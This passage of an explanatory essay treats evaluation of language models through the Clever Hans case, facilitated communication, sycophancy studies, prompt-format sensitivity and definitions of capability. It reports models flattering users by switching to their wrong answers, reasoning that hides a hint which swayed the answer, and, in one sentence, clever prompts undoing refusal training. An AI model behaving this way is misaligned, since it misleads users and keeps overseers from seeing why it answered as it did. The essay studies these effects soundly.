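Lemoine told LaMDA outright what he hoped to hear. Most people who test a model are more careful, but even a careful questioner can give away the answer without noticing, as happened in the classic case of the horse Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping his foot. He seemed to read, do sums, know the calendar and pick out the wrong note in a chord. He answered several people besides his owner, Mr von Osten, so a trick by the owner seemed unlikely. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained how Hans did it.

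For each kind of task, Pfungst ran some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present was supposed to know it. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
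| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the right-hand column to chance. Performance was slightly better on the calendar test, with 4 correct answers out of 14, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the day of the week for those four dates. So keeping the answer from the questioner is not enough if someone else in view knows it.

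Pfungst then looked for the sense that Hans was using. With large blinders on, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89 percent of 56 right when he could. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been less clear because Hans kept straining to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted those 39 as trials in which Hans saw nothing. Counting them that way raises the success rate without sight from 24 percent to about 53 percent, and makes it look as if Hans did not need to see anyone.

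The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

The questioners gave their cues without knowing it. Pfungst had been making the same movement himself and noticed only after he saw it in von Osten. In the laboratory he took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while people concentrated on a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the movements, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for.

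Von Osten's own theory was that Hans could hear him silently saying the question to himself. He tested this by blocking the supposed sound, and Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. With the sound unblocked, Hans got all 28 right. But when Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave correct answers even with the sound blocked. Pfungst concluded that von Osten had been influenced by his own expectations, which presumably changed how he moved. A questioner who expects a result can therefore produce it, even in an experiment designed to test his theory.

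### Finding out whose answer it is

If a subject stops answering correctly when the questioner doesn't know the answer, its earlier success depended on the questioner's knowledge. A tester can learn more by giving the questioner and the subject different information and seeing whose appears in the answer.

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, removed the questioner's cues from tests of 11 disabled children in two Finnish schools. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm as the person points to letters on a keyboard. The children's messages were often full sentences, and because of these messages school staff believed six of the children had normal or even superior intelligence.

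In one test, each child saw pictures of a car, a train, a cup and a glass, and had to type what was in them. The helper had a sheet of different pictures, including a woman eating a sandwich and a man at a bus stop, but didn't know they were different. All 34 answers were wrong. Of the 24 that made sense, 13 contained things that appeared only in the helper's pictures, such as "bus, person stands at the bus stop". Across all the typing tests the researchers counted, answers were right in 81 of 100 trials when the helper knew the answer and in 3 of 190 when the helper did not.

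Supporters of the method object that controlled tests are unnatural and make people anxious, and that some disabled people have trouble finding the exact word. To address this, the researchers had the school's own speech therapist run the sessions with helpers the children knew, and she accepted approximate answers. Trouble finding words might explain why a child fails to type "cup", but it doesn't explain why the child types about a bus stop that only the helper has seen.

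The help also concealed some real abilities. One boy could write his name with a pen, but he typed "gåujy" when a helper whose eyes were closed guided his hand. A girl who typed nonsense with help could name the same pictures aloud and write the words by herself. Removing the questioner's contribution can therefore reveal competence as well as correct a false impression of it.

### Agreement with the user

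A language model cannot see a user's head move, but it can read any opinion the user includes in the prompt. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that five leading assistants shifted towards answers that users suggested. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma's group traced this to training, because human raters, and the models trained to predict their ratings, favour agreeable answers over correct ones.

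In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on newer models. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese web searches, with each model's reasoning mode on and off. The models could also answer "uncertain". When the user said they believed the wrong answer, accuracy fell in five of the six settings, by at most 5.2 percentage points.

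The small drop in overall accuracy is a net figure. With reasoning off, DeepSeek changed 12.1 percent of its correct answers to the user's wrong answer and another 18.4 percent to "uncertain", so many other answers must have become correct. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

The models were much more likely to follow the user on questions where they were initially uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56.1 percent of its "uncertain" answers to the user's wrong answer. Reasoning reduced some kinds of change and increased others. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which compared three ways of justifying a wrong suggestion, also did not find that step-by-step reasoning clearly protected models.

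Liu and colleagues told the models to judge the facts independently of the user's belief. This raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but not DeepSeek's or Doubao's. It is safer to leave the cue out of a test than to include it and tell the model to ignore it.

"Are you sure?" is a different kind of cue, because it expresses doubt without naming an answer. In an older experiment by Laban and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues cite, this kind of challenge changed 46 percent of answers on average across ten models. To measure how much more a named answer adds, Gupta and colleagues took a similar objection and inserted the answer the user supposedly preferred. On small open models, this raised the share of replies matching that answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

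Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, shows that doubt alone rarely corrects a mistake. Tran used 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, had answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. Further repetition corrected two of the answers, and a fresh conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the phrasing. Challenging the model without offering an answer mainly unsettled answers that had been right. Larger models may be steadier. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored no more than 0.10 on an index of sycophancy in two scenarios in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026).

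A tester can also give away the answer by deciding when to stop. Suppose a model guesses on yes/no questions and always switches when challenged, and the tester asks "are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. About half of the model's first answers are right, and it corrects the rest when challenged. It gets a perfect score by guessing, much as Hans reached the right number by tapping until somebody's head moved. To prevent this, the tester should decide on any follow-up questions in advance and ask them after both right and wrong answers.

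### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not show a tester whether a cue influenced that answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged them. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the team found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

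Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. It worked like this:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others imitated a leaked answer key.
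3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model picks option B in a chemistry question. In a second conversation, it is told that a professor believes the answer is C. It then picks C, and its reasoning is three paragraphs of chemistry in favour of C. Someone who saw only the second conversation would have no reason to suspect that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

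Averaged across hint types, the models switched to the hinted wrong option in 20.2 to 44.6 percent of trials. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The figure was 53.9 percent for the professor hint.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main method had a language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords such as "professor", and gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. So neither study gives a reliable general rate. But even with Young's more generous method, about 17 percent of cases had no acknowledgement.

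A user may also see less of the model's output than the tester does. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93 percent of cases but never in its final answers.

A model's explanation is also generated text, so once something has made option C probable, an argument for C is likely too, whether or not chemistry made C probable. The hint may therefore have affected the answer even if the explanation leaves it out, and an explanation that mentions the hint doesn't show that it changed the answer, since the model might have chosen C anyway. Young could tell which hints had mattered only by comparing answers with and without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, even without planted hints, reasoning models' accounts of how they reached an answer are not entirely faithful, though they are generally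 more faithful than those of other models.

People have the same difficulty. Von Osten sincerely explained in detail how Hans got his answers, and he was wrong. An explanation can still help researchers choose which cue to test next.

### Measuring the effect of a cue

The homework company could test its assistant for cues as follows, again using puzzles about objects in sealed containers:

1. Keep the answer from whoever words the questions. One person describes a set-up, and somebody else works out whether the reading on the scale rises, falls or stays the same, but only after the wording is final. For sums, a program can draw the numbers at random.
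2. Make three versions of each question. The neutral version has no cue. The correct-cue version adds "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer, and the wrong-cue version adds the same words followed by a wrong one. A script should insert these from the answer key, so that nobody who knows the answer touches the wording.
3. Put each version to the model in a new conversation, and repeat it. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers each time. If a model gives way to the user in a fifth of its answers, a tester who looks only at its single most likely answer will see no effect at all.
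4. Score the answers without knowing which version they came from.
5. Calculate

$$\text{cue effect} = \text{accuracy with correct cue} - \text{accuracy with wrong cue}.$$

Here are invented results for three models, in percent:

| Model | Neutral | Correct cue | Wrong cue | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 73 | 63 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 88 | 28 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The figures for A and B come from assuming that a model follows the cue on a share $f$ of the questions, whatever they are about, and answers the rest as it would have without a cue, with accuracy $a$. Its accuracy is then $f + (1-f)a$ with a correct cue and $(1-f)a$ with a wrong one, so the cue effect is $f$. A follows the cue on 10 percent of questions and B on 60 percent.

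If the tester always accidentally gave away the right answer, B would look like the better model, with 88 percent against 73. Cueing a wrong answer shows how much of that score came from the tester, just as showing the helpers different pictures revealed who was typing.

C follows the user only on the 30 percent of questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Its cue effect is larger than A's, but a wrong cue does not lower its score, whereas the same cue lowers A's by 7 points and B's by 42. Without the neutral version, a judge could not see this difference. The neutral score is also the right measure of what the model can do with these puzzles by itself. The wording of a neutral question can still favour one answer, and detecting that takes a separate test.

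### When it is right to listen

One could object that understanding includes taking account of what other people believe. A pupil whose physics teacher tells her she is wrong ought to think again, and it would be odd to mark her down for doing so. Liu and colleagues similarly say that following a user's correct belief may be appropriate updating rather than sycophancy.

The objection is right about what a sensible listener does, and we can calculate how far such a listener should move. For example, a model might answer a certain kind of yes/no question correctly 70 percent of the time on its own, while a user is right 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree, the odds that the model is right are 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.28 to 0.18, so it should keep its answer. If the user is an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the odds become 0.07 to 0.27, and the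 model should switch.

The tester can also vary the source of the cue, which could be a physicist, a classmate, or a coin the user has just tossed. A model that takes proper account of other people's beliefs should follow the physicist more than the classmate and ignore the coin. If it follows all three equally, it is not weighing what other people know.

Even when the model is right to defer, its answer is poor evidence that it understands the subject. A pupil who copies from a physicist may be acting sensibly, but her correct answer reflects the physicist's knowledge. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. Chen and colleagues allow claims that treat a person and a machine as a single unit, and a test of such a claim should include the person's hints. The Finnish children and their helpers were quite good at naming objects together, but the schools had made a claim about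 the children alone.

A developer should not aim only for a cue effect of zero, because a model that never changes its answer would meet that goal no matter how many of its answers are wrong. In one scenario in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting scored zero for sycophancy but 0.76 for stubbornness.

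## Changing the wording and the role, and measuring what stays the same

Even a question without cues has a wording and a format, and the model answers it in some role. If a homework assistant understands why the scale under the fly's jar stays steady, rephrasing the question should not change its answer. A tester can check this by keeping the problem the same, changing the wording, format or role, and counting how many answers change.

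### Changes that leave the problem alone

| Change | Example with the fly in the jar | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Takes off and hovers" becomes "is now flying" | The new wording drops a fact, such as that the jar is sealed |
| Answer format | Free text instead of three options | The new format leaves no room to reason |
| Order of options | "Stays the same" moves from last place to first | One option refers to the others, like "none of the above" |
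| Role | Physics teacher instead of general assistant | The role calls for wrong answers, as a bored teenager's might |
| Number of examples | Three solved puzzles come first instead of none | A solved puzzle gives away the solution to this one |

A change that looks neutral can still make the task harder. The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, by Terra Blevins, describes an experiment with GPT-NeoX, an older open model with 20 billion weights. After a few labelled examples, the model had to mark each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. When Blevins swapped the labels, so that nouns might carry the label for verbs, the model did much worse and often gave a word its usual label anyway. Replacing the labels with numbers hurt its performance much less. A person who had to call every noun a verb would make mistakes too, so the result with swapped labels is weak evidence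 about whether the model can tell nouns from verbs.

### What formatting did to older models

In 2023, tests of this kind gave alarming results. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts: capital letters, spaces, line breaks, the punctuation after a heading such as "Passage", and the use of letters or numerals for the options. In each of 53 tasks, a model saw worked examples and then chose a label or an option.

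On one task, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B sorted passages by which of four kinds of stereotype they involved. It scored 4.3 percent when the prompt had a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 percent without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

Sclar and colleagues summarise such differences as the *spread*. If $m(p_i)$ is a model's accuracy on a task with format $p_i$, then

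$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i).$$

With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B in a search of 320 formats. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a largest spread of 56.2 points in a similar search but a median of only 6.4, so the extreme cases are a poor guide to what a user would usually have seen. Spread also grows with the number of formats tried. Going from ten formats to twenty would add at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks, so a fair comparison of two spreads requires checking how many formats were used for each.

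Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. The order of a published ranking based on a single format could therefore depend on an unreported formatting choice. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report the range of accuracy over plausible formats, but they accept that someone building a product may reasonably pick one format that works and keep it.

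### How much of the effect came from the scoring

Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for the options, say A, B, C and D, and count the most probable as its choice, without having the model write an answer. If the prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct option is", all four probabilities may be tiny, and their order may mean very little. Other tests search the model's reply for a fixed string, so a test searching for "stays the same" will mark "the reading does not change" as wrong.

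Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much this matters by running seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. Where they could, they scored the answers both by the usual rigid method and by having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each reply and decide whether it matched the correct answer.

Under rigid scoring, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25 to 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model did the scoring, Gemma-2 averaged about 90 percent with a standard deviation of half a point. Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared how four open models ranked under different templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order, and the average agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

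Crude scoring exaggerates the effect of the frame, but correcting this does not require an AI judge. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's.

This criticism applies to Sclar and colleagues, whose LLaMA results rest on comparing the probabilities of the options. Their own data also suggest that scoring matters. A single change of layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24 percent of cases when they required the reply to begin with the exact answer, but in only 11 percent when they compared probabilities. However, Hua and colleagues tested newer models, all trained to follow instructions, and did not rescore LLaMA-2, so some of the older models may really have been as fragile as they looked.

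An AI judge's verdicts may also depend on how its instructions frame the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two differently worded instructions that meant the same thing. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 7. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is harder than the task Hua and colleagues gave their judge, which was to check a reply against a known answer. They also compared their judge's verdicts with those of human annotators and found close agreement. A tester who can't make that comparison should at least try a second wording of the judge's instructions.

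The newest model that Hua and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025, and developers have since replaced it several times. Their current models are probably no more sensitive to a colon in the prompt than Gemma-2 was. But the twelve templates mainly varied the instructions and the answer format, so the results give little reason to expect the same consistency when the role or the worked examples change.

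### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a tester puts $n$ problems to a model under each of $k$ frames. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets problem $i$ right under frame $j$, and 0 if it gets it wrong. The mean accuracy is

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}.$$

The best and worst accuracy are the highest and lowest scores for a single frame. The share of problems that the model gets right under every frame is

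$$\text{all-frame share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{i1}x_{i2}\cdots x_{ik},$$

since one wrong answer makes the whole product zero.

Here are invented results for two models on 100 puzzles about objects in containers, each with three possible answers.

| Frame | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72 | 70 |
| Paraphrase | 70 | 72 |
| Options in a different order | 71 | 68 |
| Role of physics teacher | 69 | 71 |
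| Three solved puzzles first | 68 | 69 |
| **Mean** | 70 | 70 |
| **Best** | 72 | 72 |
| **Worst** | 68 | 68 |
| **Right under every frame** | 66 | 40 |
| **Right under at least one frame** | 74 | 90 |

Both models have the same mean, best and worst scores, and the same spread. But D gets 66 puzzles right and 26 wrong under every frame, so its result depends on the frame for only 8. E gets 40 right and 10 wrong under every frame, and gets each of the other 50 right under three frames out of five. E's total hardly changes between frames because it fails different puzzles under different frames.

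A pupil who brings E one of those 50 puzzles will get a right or wrong answer depending on how she phrases it. With D, the frame rarely matters, and a developer could list the kinds of puzzle that D can't do.

E looks more able in the last row, but a model that guessed at random would get about 87 of the 100 puzzles right under at least one frame, because the chance of five wrong guesses in a row is $(2/3)^5$, or 13 percent. The all-frame share is hard to reach by luck, since the chance of five right guesses in a row is 1 in 243. Its weakness is that adding frames can lower it but never raise it. For comparison, if a model's answers under different frames were independent, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the all-frame share would be $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent. The share can never exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single frame, here 68 percent. D is almost at that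 ceiling, and E is about halfway up to it.

Some of E's inconsistency might come from the random choice of tokens rather than the frames. To check, the tester should also ask each model the plain question five times and calculate the same share. If E gets only 40 puzzles right on all five runs, the frames have added nothing to its inconsistency.

Real models' total scores can also stay steady while their answers to individual questions change. To compare with human judgement, Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each benchmark and had people mark one model's answers under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 got the same mark, right or wrong, under every template for 86 percent of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the figure was 52 percent. The software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

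Hua and colleagues see these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. That is fair for the total score. But on about half of the hard questions, the answer was right with at least one template and wrong with another, though a single odd result among twelve is enough to count a question as inconsistent. For judging whether Gemma-2 understands the chemistry in a particular question, this inconsistency matters more than the steady average.

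### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in poor light or when distracted, but he still has the ability. Chen and colleagues note that performance can hide a competence that would show under other conditions, and can also exceed any real ability.

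Success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one, as is also true when a model plays a role. If a model reliably solves new problems, and nothing in the frame gives away the answers, it must have some ability that explains its success. A single failure may have other causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several, including ambiguous wording, an unlucky random sample during generation and software that misreads the answer.

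Repeated failure does count, though. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it. Suppose also that a model with the ability would show it under 60 percent of reasonable frames, and a model without it would never succeed. If the model then fails under five frames, the probability that it has the ability drops from 50 percent to

$$\frac{0.4^5}{0.4^5 + 1} \approx 1\%.$$

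The calculation assumes that the frames fail independently. If all five require a one-word answer, they are nearly the same test, and the judge learns much less. Trying five frames that differ in kind is better than trying fifty paraphrases.

### When does a model have a capability?

In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and does not depend on small changes to the questions or prompts. The paper calls a capability *latent* if prompting or some other intervention can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need more training.

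The average depends on which prompts go into it. If a model solves the jar puzzles whenever it has room to reason, but half of the prompts allow only one word, its average may fall below the baseline. That result is useful if the homework company's pupils will use prompts in the same proportions, but it may mislead a researcher who wants to know what the model can do.

Harding and Sharadin begin with a view they think most people in machine learning hold without saying so, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the way the software picks tokens, and everything else around the problem. This definition allows for a model failing in a bad frame at something it can do, but it also credits models with abilities they may not have. If a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34,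 the model correctly outputs 57, but this doesn't show whether it can add.

They add a condition to exclude such cases. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when *trying*. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions in which the model succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task.

"Trying" sounds like a state of mind, but Harding and Sharadin don't want the definition to depend on whether models have any. They offer a test of behaviour instead. An output counts as directed at a task if:

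1. it changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and
2. it stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter.

The model that has to output 57 fails the first part of the test, because it still answers 57 when the sum changes to 24 plus 34. A model that is really adding should answer 58 to the new sum, and should still answer 57 when the original is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model can pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it attempts addition but always gets a result one too high.

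The account explains some effects of framing rather well. A few worked examples can get a model to attempt the intended task, while an instruction to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it stop attempting them, which is why a clever prompt can sometimes bring the harmful behaviour back.

Trying is still hard to define. Harding and Sharadin point out that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change of wording matters, so the second part of the test can't be applied. They also accept that no test of behaviour can separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, such as real understanding of meaning and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. They suggest looking inside the model in such cases. They also consider a model trained so perfectly that no prompt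 could get it to attempt hate speech. It might succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability.

The test of trying also makes consistency harder to measure. If a model's answer changes with an irrelevant change of wording, the answer counts as not directed at the task, and the tester discards it. Suppose a model answers 100 puzzles, 80 of its answers change with the wording, and 18 of the remaining 20 are right. It scores 90 percent on the puzzles it "tried". But the 80 discarded answers may well be from puzzles it didn't understand, in which case the test has misclassified confusion as a lack of effort. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems. Testers who use their method should therefore always report how many answers they discarded.

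### A frame that contains the solution

If a bad frame can hide a model's ability, it makes sense to look for a better one. But a long search can produce a frame that contains what the model was supposed to work out itself.

This can happen by luck alone. Suppose every frame is equally good, and each answer has an independent 70 percent chance of being right. On 100 puzzles, most frames will score between 65 and 75. If the tester tries 1,000 frames and keeps the best, it will score about 85, although it is no better than the rest. There is a general limit on this effect. If the tester fixes $N$ frames in advance and draws $n$ problems at random from a larger pool, the best-scoring frame's result will exceed its true accuracy, on average, by no more than

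$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 frames, the limit is 19 percentage points for 100 problems and 6 for 1,000 problems. The limit no longer applies if the tester rewrites the prompt after looking at the wrong answers, because the answers can then end up in the prompt. The answer key to 100 puzzles with three options each contains 158 bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a sentence or two could in principle hold the whole key.

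The tester can expose both faults by making no further changes to the frame and testing it on puzzles written after the search. A frame that scored well by luck will fall back to 70 percent, and so will one that encodes the old answer key.

Some help survives this test. Consider two frames for the puzzles about containers:

- "You are a careful physics tutor. Work through the problem step by step before you answer."
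- "Remember that anything flying inside a sealed container still counts towards the weight on the scale."

Both might raise the score on new puzzles about sealed containers, but only the second states the principle the puzzles are meant to test. To measure what a frame adds, the tester can delete every sentence that makes a claim about the subject and run the test again. The tester can also give the frame to a pupil who has not studied physics, or to a much weaker model. If either now passes too, the frame supplied the understanding.

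A prompt's brevity can also be evidence in a model's favour. According to The Gradient, a short instruction and a few examples have very little room for knowledge, so almost everything the model needs for the task must already be inside it. With a few labelled examples, GPT-NeoX could tell at least 80 percent of the time whether words like "walk" and "plants" were nouns or verbs in a given sentence. Those examples could not have listed every use of such words, so the prompt had not supplied the knowledge. But Blevins then searched the model's training text and found many examples of words with the same labels attached, so some of the knowledge may have come from practice on the very task.

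### Comparing people and models on equal terms

Researchers who test people set up a frame with some care. They explain the task, let participants practise, and often exclude anyone who misunderstood, whereas a model may get only the question.

The psychologist Andrew Lampinen re-examined a comparison of this kind. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested people and models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The farmers that the vet near the barns visits get up early." The verb "visits" has to agree with "vet", even though the plural "barns" comes right before it and the plural "farmers" comes earlier. The models did worse than people, and on the hardest sentences they did worse than chance. But only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen put a few example sentences in the prompt, much less help than the people had received, large models did better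 than the people. They also handled sentences nested more deeply than any that had been tested on people. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people might also have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

The first study measured what those models did with no preparation, which may be how people use them. It did not show that people had a grammatical competence that the models lacked.

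Lampinen's examples could in principle have taught the models the grammar instead of reminding them of it. But a few short sentences seem too little to teach nested agreement from nothing, and the models' success with deeper nesting also suggests that they had already learned it. The people tested were trained for longer, and that training could also have taught them the grammar instead of reminding them of it.

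Harding and Sharadin conclude from cases like this that a comparison of competence should give each system the conditions that suit it best, as long as the frame doesn't supply the answers. Identical conditions may hold back one system more than another. Some evaluators prefer to keep prompts the same for all models because users won't search for the ideal one. This is also reasonable, but it compares what an ordinary user will get from the systems rather than what they can do.

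### Do people depend on frames too?

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a reasoning task with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. Typically, at most about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose A and 4.

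In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a social version of the Wason selection task. Each card stood for someone in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three quarters of the students correctly chose to turn over the beer and 16 cards, while none solved a version with letters and numbers.

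Both rules have the form "if P, then Q", and in both the correct cards are the one showing P and the one showing that Q is false. If a language model solved one version and failed the other, critics would probably put its success down to memorisation. Griggs and Cox explained their students' success in much the same way, saying that the students could draw on their experience of drinking laws. Other psychologists have proposed that people have special ways of reasoning about permission or cheats.

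But the bar version may change more than the frame. With the letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the bar, they take the rule as given and look for someone breaking it, which may be easier. If so, comparing the two versions doesn't show that a change of frame alone can hide a human ability, but it still shows how easily a tester can misjudge people by changing what looks like only the story around a problem. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found that language models also did better on Wason's task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

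So dependence on frames does not by itself separate models from people, but the older models did depend on different things. No one would expect a person's score to rise from 4 to 83 percent because two colons were removed. People are more sensitive to what a problem is about and what it seems to be for. To find out whether a current model still differs in this way, a tester could make the same changes for people and the model and compare which ones lower their scores. If the same changes lowered both scores by similar amounts, the model would differ from people only in degree, at least on that task.

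In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt argues that people and language models differ in kind. He distinguishes co-text, the words around a word, from a broader context that includes the situation, people's behaviour and the world they share. The words "This is a very insightful paper" don't show on their own whether the speaker means praise or sarcasm. People draw on the whole situation, even as babies who don't yet know any words. In Durt's view, a model has only co-text, including the text or numbers that stand for a picture. Like Bender and Koller, he concludes that a model can't understand meaning. But he grants that it makes up for the missing context remarkably well, because the patterns it has learned come from people who did have that context.

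Part of this argument weakens when the person and the model get the same information. Someone in the room can see the speaker raise an eyebrow, but neither a person nor a model can see that in a transcript. If both have only the words, the test may find no difference in how they interpret the remark. Durt could reply that the human reader has been present at similar conversations. But that is a difference in causal history, and it leaves open how much a model's answers will change with the frame.

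## Changing the problem to tell a grasped concept from a remembered pattern

A model that has memorised "the reading stays the same" will give that answer about the fly in the jar however a tester rewords the question, so consistent answers don't show whether it understands the concept. To find out, the tester keeps the frame fixed and changes the problem so that the memorised answer is wrong but a model that grasps the concept will still answer correctly.

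The wire cage hung from a spring balance, where the air escapes and the reading drops, is a change of this kind. A model might answer the two questions in several ways:

| Jar | Cage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | It remembers the answer to the famous puzzle |
| Lower | Lower | It treats a flying thing as never weighing on a scale |
| Same | Lower | It grasps the physics, or it guessed well |

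With three possible answers to each question, a guesser gets both right one time in nine, so the tester needs more variations. In one, the fly folds its wings inside the sealed jar and drops. The reading is lower until the fly lands, because almost nothing is holding it up. A model that has only learned "sealed means same, open means lower" will get this wrong.

The new version should not require knowledge beyond the concept. If a model has never learned what a spring balance is, we can learn little about its grasp of moving air from its mistake about the cage. The tester also has to check that people who understand the concept pass. Much of the dispute over the best-known experiments is about whether they met these conditions.

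### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions are enough to catch it.

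To make this exact, let $X$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation $f$ gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Call the correct interpretation $f^*$, and let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

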